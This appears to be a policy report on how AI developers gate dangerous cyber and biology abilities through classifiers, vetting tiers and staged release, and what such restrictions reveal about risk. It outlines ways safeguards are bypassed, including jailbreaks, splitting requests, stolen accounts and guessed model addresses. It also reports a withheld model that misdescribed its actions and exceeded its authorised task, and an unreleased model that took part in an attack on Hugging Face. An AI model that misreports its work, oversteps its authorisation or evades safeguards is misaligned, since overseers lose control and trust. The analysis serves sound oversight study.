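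Anthropic's classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak gets slightly past the classifiers and reaches only requests in this margin. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon reported in June was of this kind. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal one would unlock far more. A wider margin makes dangerous jailbreaks harder to find but also blocks more honest users.

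Rerouting a blocked request to a weaker model is better for users than refusing it, but it is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task well. In November, Anthropic was sending Fable's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and its blocked cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8. It may have kept the older model for cyber because newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, are too good at hacking.

Classifiers can miss an attacker who divides a job into many requests that each look innocent. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days by default so that it can look for patterns across requests. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee reads it.

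For businesses that can't let a supplier keep their data, Anthropic has designed a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and runs automated checks there. By default the customer, not Anthropic, does any human review. The system should help catch a stolen account or a dishonest employee, but it offers less protection if the customer itself is malicious.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

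Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders before attackers had anything similar. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes the first members as a consortium of technology companies. In early June Anthropic expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

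Anthropic's classifiers monitored the partners for misuse of the model but did not block anything, according to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's system card. A partner's employee who tried to misuse the model would therefore have received an answer, and Anthropic could only have acted afterwards. To prevent misuse, Anthropic relied on choosing the right organisations and on those organisations controlling their staff.

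Anthropic meant this arrangement to be temporary. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that cheap, fast models with strong cyber abilities would soon arrive, and presented the programme as a way to push institutions to prepare for them.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 pair

With Fable 5, Anthropic moved from restricting users to restricting requests. At launch, the classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation all sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

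The biology classifier was by far the broadest. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer thought this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Releasing the model without waiting meant that programmers and accountants got it sooner, but biologists could not use it for most of their work.

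Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, and at first did not tell users when it did so. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for an attacker to probe, but an honest user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the developer limited its help.

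The safeguards on Mythos 5 vary by user. Anthropic lifted only the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners, so a power company's security team gains no extra help with virology. Anthropic also planned to lift only the biology safeguards for selected biologists.

The boundary between the two products has also moved. Since September, Fable 5.1 has been able to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers used to block. Requests for exploits, penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's own systems) and vulnerability scans of compiled programs still go to an Opus model.

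### GPT-6 Astra and the Daybreak tiers

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code and repairs flaws, but refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit to show that a flaw is real. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, added classifiers around it, and checks for misuse afterwards. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure seems to measure only the model's own refusals, so the classifiers may stop some of the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

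OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says this group included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme. Wider access for defenders would follow through Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that screen cyber requests to OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red provides separate models OpenAI has trained for security work.

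OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, at different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused them. Blue is useful for more ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malware, which the classifiers had been interrupting. The figures also suggest that somebody who got past only the classifiers on the public product would gain little, since they would still have to overcome the model's training. Because of this protection, OpenAI has to train and maintain another model for the people who need to write exploits.

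One of OpenAI's example prompts asked for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts its browser cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while Sol refused with and without the classifiers. A penetration tester or a thief could have written that prompt, so OpenAI has to check the user as well as the request. It requires identity checks and legal promises about how applicants will use the models, and from 1 September it also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key.

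### Vetting defenders and life scientists

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, launched in February 2026, gives verified people access to more capable models in stages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. In its overview of the scheme, OpenAI says members may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test or analyse.

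Anthropic replaced its single level of cyber access with three in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out in detail.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
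| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks and controls its employees' devices, and provide evidence of its security work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data.

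A two-day check can establish a person's identity but not their intentions. It still deters some misuse, because someone who has handed over a passport is easier to identify and prosecute, and can't easily return under another name after a ban.

Vetting matters even more in biology, where legitimate research can look like preparing a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the organism that causes the disease they want to prevent. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A classifier given only the request is unlikely to distinguish such work from an attack, but a university's biosafety committee may know why the scientist is asking.

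OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Anthropic developed its equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government. Anthropic had promised in June that some biologists would get access within weeks, but in September it had only just enrolled the first participants and hadn't yet opened the program to the wider field. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic told other biologists and chemists that they would have to keep using Opus models for the time being.

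### Comparing a public release with a vetted one

A simple calculation can compare a public model that has safeguards with a restricted model that has none. Let *N* be the number of users, *m* the fraction of them who are malicious, and *f* the fraction of malicious users against whom the safeguards fail. Then

expected misusers = *N* × *m* × *f*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a public model has 100 million users and one in a million is malicious, which makes 100 malicious users. If the safeguards fail against 5% of them, 5 get through. Suppose a restricted model has 10,000 vetted users and one in 100,000 is malicious. With no safeguards, every malicious user gets through, so the expected number of misusers is 0.1, or on average one for every ten such releases.

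The public release would match the restricted one only if its safeguards failed against no more than 0.1% of malicious users, or 0.1 out of 100. Safeguards that stop 95 out of 100 attackers would still leave five misusers, 50 times as many as vetting does in this example.

When a developer releases both versions together, the two figures add up to 5.1. Cancelling the restricted version would reduce that total by about 2%, while halving the failure rate of the public safeguards would reduce it by almost half. With a pair like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the developer should therefore worry most about the public version, unless its safeguards are far better or the vetted users much less trustworthy than the example assumes.

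### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation gives an average, which hides the danger of a shared jailbreak. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody posts a universal jailbreak online and all 100 malicious users use it, and that otherwise the safeguards stop all of them. The expected number of misusers is still 5, but the developer now faces either none or 100. It may have to find and repair the weakness while many of them are already misusing the model. Anthropic has set up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock.

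Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose 10 of the 100 malicious users are experts and the safeguards fail against 32% of them, while the other 90 are amateurs and the safeguards fail against 2%. Again 5 users get through, but about 3.2 of them are experts. If an expert does 100 times as much damage as an amateur, experts cause more than 99% of the harm. A developer that measured its failure rate on amateurs would report 2% and miss most of that harm.

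An attacker can get around vetting by stealing the account of someone who has passed it. If criminals took over one in 1,000 of the 10,000 vetted accounts, there would be 10 misusers, twice as many as in the public release, and they would face no safeguards. Requiring hardware keys may therefore prevent more misuse than making the interviews stricter.

According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, a group of outsiders on the chat service Discord reached Mythos, a restricted model, by using a contractor's access and guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits. If so, the restriction could fail without anyone on the approved list acting maliciously.

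Anyone who stole the weights would bypass both designs, no matter how few customers the developer had approved. Restricting access reduces the risk of theft only if it also limits how many people and computers can reach the weights.

Nobody knows the real values of *m* and *f*, and they are unlikely to stay the same, because a more dangerous model attracts more malicious users and people keep finding new jailbreaks after release. The calculation can still show which number a developer most needs to improve, but it can't show that a particular release is safe.

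### The cost to legitimate users

Suppose, with the same invented figures, that a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the public model's legitimate users. It would block about a million of them to stop 95 malicious ones. When attackers are this rare, nearly everyone the classifier blocks is a legitimate user, even if it is quite accurate.

The published rates for Fable look low. At launch, Anthropic reported that classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and it later published several reductions:

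- In August, an update cut biology interventions by about 85%.
- In September, Fable 5.1 brought about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Fable 5.
- In November, Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by a further 60% or so and biology blocks by about 40%.

If the two cyber figures are comparable, Fable 5.2 interrupts security work about a sixth as often as Fable 5 did. Part of the September reduction came from allowing Fable to search for vulnerabilities, so better classifiers do not explain all of it.

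These figures count interventions, and Anthropic has not said what share of them were mistakes. An average also hides differences between users, since a virologist could see a block in every session and a novelist may never see one. Silicon Canals reported that at launch, Fable 5 could not explain what a prion (a type of infectious protein) is without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

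Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their test scores is another measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, even though Opus models completed some of the tasks that Fable's classifiers blocked. On a test of scientific computing, the gap was much smaller, with Mythos 5.2 at 75.3% and Fable 5.2 at 74.6%, according to Anthropic. The loss is modest for most customers and greatest for security researchers and biologists, whose work the model could help most with. For them, the speed of the vetting programmes matters more than the average rate of blocks.

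OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives no rate for wrongly blocked requests, but warns that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Some of these interruptions have nothing to do with malicious users, because OpenAI also monitors Astra for actions that its user has not authorised. This monitoring can halt a long task with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but a task running through another company's software stops.

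### How far the frameworks bind developers

Developers write their own safety frameworks, judge whether they have complied, and can change the text. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic changed the policy so that it would not have to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

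Anthropic argues that a pause by one company doesn't stop the others. If the more careful developers paused, the less careful ones would set the pace of development, and the public could end up less safe. The developers that paused would also find it harder to do safety research on the most capable models, because they would no longer have them.

Critics object that a promise to pause matters only when a developer has a lot to lose by keeping it, and that Anthropic has exempted itself in exactly that situation. The leading developers are often only months apart, so the exemption could apply most of the time. It could also prevent a pause that everyone wanted. If two developers are level and each will pause only if it is well ahead, neither will pause, even if both think the next model is too dangerous to build.

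Anthropic's argument is more convincing for training than for release. A company that fears falling behind can keep training a model, and use it for research, without selling it to everyone. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview less than two months after it changed the policy and dropped the promise. But a company can end a voluntary restriction, and the pressure to release grows when a competitor already sells something similar.

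OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to say publicly when it does so.

The frameworks still have some influence. OpenAI delayed Astra and gave it the highest cyber rating when a lower one would have been more convenient. Employees, customers and governments can also hold a developer to a framework it has published. A law could require developers to follow their published frameworks, but unless it also set minimum standards, a developer could weaken its framework and still comply.

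## What restricted access does and does not show about risk

When a developer offers a model only to chosen organisations, it is natural to conclude that the model is dangerous. The conclusion depends on four premises:

- The developer restricted the model because of its own risk assessment.
- The assessment found more dangerous ability than models already on sale have.
- The danger is that someone will use the model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
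- Ability measured in tests means a real risk of harm outside them.

A restriction may still make sense if one of these premises is false, but people who assume all four may worry about the wrong thing.

### Reasons other than danger

Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of cyber risk. When it announced the model in April 2026, it warned that without the necessary safeguards, attackers could use abilities like the model's to exploit flaws in the world's most important software. But a developer might also restrict a model because it has too few computers to serve everyone, wants to keep the price high or attract publicity, fears lawsuits or copying by competitors, or is under pressure from a government.

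That April, the business newsletter Stratechery set out the commercial reasons for restricting access to Mythos. *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argued that Anthropic was already short of computing capacity for its existing models. Many subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use, so opening Mythos to them would have made the shortage worse without bringing in much more money. Selling the model to a few large companies that could pay well made better business sense.

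Anthropic said that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But it was responding to a report about a plan to admit more companies to the programme, and it could have had enough capacity for those companies and far too little for the public. Some officials doubted that it had enough even for the companies. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, David Sacks and others believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to provide more.

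Stratechery also pointed to copying as a reason to restrict access. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. A model is much harder to copy in this way when only a few dozen known organisations can use it, and a developer can charge more for a model that is hard to copy.

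Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June helps to test these explanations. Anthropic put the model on general sale at double the price of its Opus models, as Axios reported, so it did not need to restrict a model to charge a high price. The release also exposed Fable 5 to copying, with a classifier as protection, so fear of copying was not enough to keep a model of this class off the market once that protection existed. The capacity explanation fits the release better, because some of the new computers may have arrived by June.

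Government pressure affected how many organisations had access. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House objected, citing security, but Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* relays a Wall Street Journal source who said that wider use could also hamper the government's own use of the model. Because Anthropic wanted a longer list, the short one in May was not a measure of the company's caution.

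Fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from concern about danger, because a more harmful model exposes its developer to larger claims. A company that restricts a model for this reason has still assessed the risk, though it may care only about harms a court could hold it responsible for.

A developer can restrict a model for several reasons at once. Stratechery supported giving Mythos to defenders while also listing Anthropic's commercial motives. The restriction is evidence of risk only if Anthropic would have been less likely to restrict a harmless model.

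### The dispute over Mythos Preview's abilities

If cheap public models could already do what Mythos Preview did, Mythos Preview's danger would be a poor explanation for restricting access to it. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether they could, on two of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. Fort has a commercial interest in the answer as an employee of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws.

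Fort took the relevant piece of code out of each program, gave it to eight small, inexpensive models, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens. The flaw in a related system, OpenBSD, was subtler, and only one model worked out the whole problem. Fort concluded that most of the value lies in the surrounding system that chooses the code for a model to examine and checks its answers.

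Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in a large body of code, while the small models in these tests were given the piece that contained them. A commenter pointed out this difference in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show that small models could find and exploit a flaw from start to finish.

Fort ran a fairer test after a reader complained. Six models each examined the faulty FreeBSD code three times and the repaired code three times. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

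False alarms at that rate would make the models almost useless for an unaided search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small blocks of code that make up software, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but wrongly flags two-thirds of the others will produce 6,660 false alarms, so only one warning in 667 will be real. The rate for ordinary functions is probably lower, because repaired code closely resembles the faulty code. But even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real flaw.

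Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to the original search. It gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

Anthropic's published results for its Mythos model also lack information about false alarms. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, noted that Mythos had produced 181 working attacks on Firefox, compared with two from Anthropic's previous flagship. Anthropic had also reported 89% agreement between its contractors and the model on the severity of 198 flaws, but it had not said how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. Schneier and Lie called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of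 seriousness" but argued that the public could not judge whether it was right.

Results from the developers of the affected software are useful because developers have to check each report before changing their code. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. A Mythos scan found only one minor flaw in the widely used program curl, whose maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But other AI tools had already scanned curl many times, and curl is much simpler than a browser. AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

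Mythos Preview therefore seems to have been much better than public models at searching large programs. It may have had little advantage once somebody had narrowed the search, so a skilled attacker using a cheap model with good software around it could have done some of the same work. The Decoder reviewed Fort's report and a similar one and found that neither settled whether Mythos was better at building exploits, which is the ability that matters most to an attacker.

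The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the restriction was a publicity device, and he summarises the pattern of events as "Scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that Anthropic's valuation rose after the April announcement and that the company released the model to everyone two months later with some guardrails.

A cautious developer would also announce the danger, build safeguards and then sell the model, so this sequence alone can't show which explanation is right. Anthropic built new safeguards and kept the version with fewer of them restricted, which a pure publicity campaign would not have required, but it also gained a great deal of attention. Stratechery mocked the April announcement as marketing based on disaster. In June, its *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepted that the model was probably better at exploiting flaws and that the cautious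 roll-out was justified. The writer's earlier scepticism gives this change of mind some weight, but it is still weak evidence because it followed use of Fable 5, not a security test.

### GPT-2's staged release

Marcus compared Mythos with GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only the smallest version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. Some of the people involved, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded or joined Anthropic.

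A model's size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In a Cornell University survey, readers' credibility scores for GPT-2's text rose by 0.65 points between the May and August versions, but by only 0.19 between the August and November versions. The small second increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

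The lack of observed misuse does not prove that the fear was baseless. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and the full model was not yet public. Barriers other than the restriction may also have prevented misuse. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had publicly released a copy of the largest version.

OpenAI also had a reason to restrict GPT-2 that did not depend on the model being especially dangerous. Its 2019 report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describes staged release as a way to gain time for studying risks and benefits between versions. Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The Allen Institute for AI had also used staged release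 for a similar model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute, praised the gradual approach in the same article but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

A developer can therefore be sincere in restricting a model that turns out not to be very harmful. A restriction alone also doesn't show which harm the developer fears. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about propaganda and spam, not about threats to computer networks or public health. The comparison with Mythos is limited, however, because OpenAI was guessing how people might use convincing text, whereas Firefox's developers had to repair flaws that Mythos had found.

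### Restricted models are not always the most capable

OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. The two models were level on The Last Ones, a UK AISI cyber range. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. On this evidence, the restricted model had little or no advantage over the public one.

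The gap was wide on a different test, ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview took complete control through 16 to 18 of the 41 browser flaws and GPT-5.5 through one or two. The Last Ones was weakly defended, so a model could finish the attack without building sophisticated exploits. Anthropic was worried about a model finding and exploiting flaws in important software, which is closer to what ExploitBench measures. The public release of GPT-5.5 therefore shows that the restricted model was not ahead at everything, but it does not show that Anthropic's restriction was pointless.

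Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a simpler case because they share one model and differ only in safeguards and vetting. Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos 5 therefore doesn't show that its underlying model is more capable.

Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 to the general public in June "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". This release also did not follow from any fall in ability. A developer with poor safeguards might have to restrict a weaker model than one that a developer with excellent safeguards could sell to everyone.

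For this reason, a model that fewer people may use isn't necessarily more capable. A ranking by access also goes out of date. By September, the public Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, was slightly better than the restricted Mythos 5.1 at rediscovering known flaws.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra over its conduct

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The cancellation came less than a month after OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, so someone with no other information might have guessed that the new model was too good at hacking.

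Another reason OpenAI gave was that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did in internal tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The model sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to the user.

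OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its extreme cyber ability and Critical rating, partly because it judged that the model behaved well. OpenAI described it as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that it followed its users' and developer's intentions more closely. Within a month of that release, OpenAI withheld another model because of how it behaved.

The two kinds of danger overlap. A model that exceeds the limits of its task can do more damage if it can also break into computers, so OpenAI may set a stricter standard of conduct for its more capable models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic worried that Mythos 5 might both misbehave and help malicious users. But the two dangers call for different remedies. Banks and software makers that heard of a dangerous new hacking model would rush to secure their systems against outside attackers. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra gave them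 more reason to check what their own AI agents were permitted to do.

### Test results and observed misuse

Even a correct assessment of a model's abilities doesn't show how much harm the model would cause. Attackers may not want to use it, may already have a tool that is as good, or may fail at a step that nobody tested. Public evidence about misuse in 2026 is limited, and much of it comes from developers.

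Three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic stated that nobody had told it of a concerning jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. This was true as far as Anthropic knew, but three days is a short time. If criminals had been causing an average of one harmful incident a day, there would still have been a 5% chance of none in three days. The lack of reports could therefore rule out only a rate higher than about one a day, and only if somebody would have noticed and reported each incident at once. That condition may not hold, because an intruder who uses a model to break into a company has no reason to disclose it.

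A longer period without misuse would also be hard to interpret. Anthropic kept Mythos from almost everyone in the two months after announcing it. Marcus remarked in June that the world had not ended in that time, but this is consistent with both a harmless model and a dangerous one that Anthropic restricted successfully. Fable's record since June comes from a model with safeguards, so it can't show what would have happened without them.

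Anthropic's autumn 2026 report on possible efforts to build biological weapons contains the most direct evidence of misuse. The cases it describes make it harder to argue that nobody wants to use AI for this purpose, but they do not show how much the models helped.

The year's best-documented damage, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, involved no malicious customer. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, played a key part, and that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. No customer had access to this model. Limiting who may buy a model reduces the risk from buyers, but does little to prevent the model from causing harm during its developer's own tests.

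The official list of users may also be incomplete. Futurism reported that Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos Preview within weeks of announcing it.

### General release does not show low risk

General sale doesn't show that a model is fairly harmless, either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with a High rating for biology, and Anthropic sells even its small Claude Haiku 5.5 with a CB-1 rating. Such ratings may be precautionary, but they show that a developer may sell a model even when it can't rule out that the model could help someone make a weapon.

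GPT-6 Astra shows the same for cybersecurity. It was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers within days of its launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But safeguards restricted those customers' access to the abilities that had led to its Critical rating.

When a developer makes a model generally available, it is claiming that the remaining risk is acceptable. For Fable 5, Anthropic argued that its safeguards and monitoring made the risk comparable to that of models already in use across the industry. This standard is relative, so if existing models are too risky, a new model could meet it and still be too risky. Repeating the comparison for each new model would never reveal the problem.

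Availability is an especially poor guide to risk with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, as UK AISI points out. Anyone can download such a model, whether the company published the weights because it judged the model safe, because it had not tested the model thoroughly, or because it believed openness was worth the risk.

### How much a restriction should change an estimate

An outsider who learns that a developer has restricted a model can use Bayes' rule to update their estimate of the chance that it is dangerous. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 30 of every 100 new frontier models cross a certain danger threshold. Developers restrict 80% of those 30, which is 24 models. They also restrict 20% of the other 70, which is 14 models, for reasons such as limited computing power or publicity. Of the 38 restricted models, 24 crossed the threshold, so the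 outsider should raise their estimate from 30% to 63%.

Now suppose the other reasons are stronger and developers restrict half of the models below the threshold. That makes 35 restricted models below the threshold and the same 24 above it. The chance that a restricted model has crossed the threshold is then 24 out of 59, or 41%.

In general, let *p* be the chance of crossing the threshold before any news of a restriction, *r*₁ the chance that a developer restricts a model that crosses it, and *r*₀ the chance that it restricts one that does not. Then

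chance of having crossed, given a restriction = *r*₁*p* ÷ (*r*₁*p* + *r*₀(1 − *p*)).

If *r*₁ and *r*₀ are equal, the restriction is not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 30%. Two people who agree about a model's likely ability can therefore disagree about what its restriction shows if they differ on how often companies restrict harmless models. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic's defenders and Marcus is of this kind.

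The example also applies to publicly released models. With the original numbers, developers release six models that cross the threshold and 56 that do not, so a released model has about a 10% chance of having crossed it. Better safeguards let developers release more of the dangerous models. If developers restrict 40% of the models that cross the threshold, they release 18 of them along with the same 56 others. The chance that a released model has crossed the threshold rises to 24%, not far below the original 30%. As safeguards improve, public release therefore becomes weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities, even if the safeguards work well.

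Nobody knows the real values, because few frontier models have been restricted, outsiders seldom learn for certain which of those crossed a threshold, and practices differ between companies. The calculation can still prevent the common error of considering how likely a dangerous model is to be restricted but not how likely a harmless one is.

### When a restriction is a costly signal

Economists call an action a costly signal when it is so expensive that people would not take it unless they believed what it implied. Such an action is better evidence of belief than a claim alone, because few people will lose a lot of money to support a false claim.

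Let *b* be what a developer gains from restricting a model whether or not it is dangerous, such as publicity or saved computing capacity. Let *c* be the profit it gives up, and *d* the additional loss it expects to avoid if the model is dangerous. A developer that thinks its model is harmless will restrict it when *b* > *c*. One that thinks its model is dangerous will restrict it when *b* + *d* > *c*. The restriction separates the two cases only when

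*b* < *c* < *b* + *d*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that *b* is $50 million and *d* is $300 million. If a restriction costs $200 million in profit, only a developer that believes its model is dangerous will accept it. If it costs $30 million, both developers will restrict their models, so outsiders learn nothing from the restriction. If it costs $400 million, neither will restrict its model, and the dangerous one goes on sale.

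Computing capacity affects the result because it changes *c*. A company with more customers than it can serve loses little revenue by restricting one model, since it can sell the same capacity to people who want another. If Stratechery was right about Anthropic's shortage, restricting Mythos Preview cost the company little and was therefore a weak signal. But Anthropic also promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Fort. If capacity was scarce, those credits used computers that could have served paying customers. Anthropic still bore some cost if it had capacity to spare, because it was turning away sales to the public. The credits may offset some of the cost by attracting customers who pay later.

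OpenAI gave a stronger signal in August by holding back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. Delaying a training run brings no publicity among customers and gives competitors time to catch up. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a developer conference was probably expensive too. A smaller example is Anthropic's decision to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it says "carries real costs" with those customers.

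A costly signal shows what the developer believes, which may be wrong. OpenAI seems to have sincerely believed that GPT-2 was dangerous, but its evidence was weak. The signal also doesn't show which danger the developer has in mind, since an expensive restriction might reflect fear of cyberattacks, bad conduct by the model, or a ruinous lawsuit.

### Restrictions that a government orders

When a government orders a restriction, outsiders learn little about the developer's own assessment. Anthropic, for example, disputed the evidence behind the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and thought the models should stay on sale. The order can't have been Anthropic's way of seeking publicity, and it cost the company a great deal. But Anthropic did not choose to bear that cost, so outsiders can't infer from it what the company believed.

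A government order can also be partly independent evidence of danger if officials acted on intelligence about foreign attackers or on classified test results. How much weight it deserves depends on what else might have led them to act. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, a designation that Axios describes as usually reserved for foreign adversaries. That makes political motives for the June order harder to rule out than they would be for a company on good terms with the administration. It does not prove that politics caused the order, which the Commerce Department issued after a report of a jailbreak.

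Published reasons would help distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic says the letter that restricted Fable 5 gave no details of the national security concern.

A request is harder to interpret than an order. After the administration's request in June, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to only a few partners, but in September it put the much more capable GPT-6 Astra on general sale. An outsider who judged the models by how widely they were first released would have wrongly concluded that Sol was more capable. OpenAI may have agreed to the request because it shared the administration's concern about Sol, or because it wanted to avoid the treatment that Anthropic had just received.

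### What an outsider should look for

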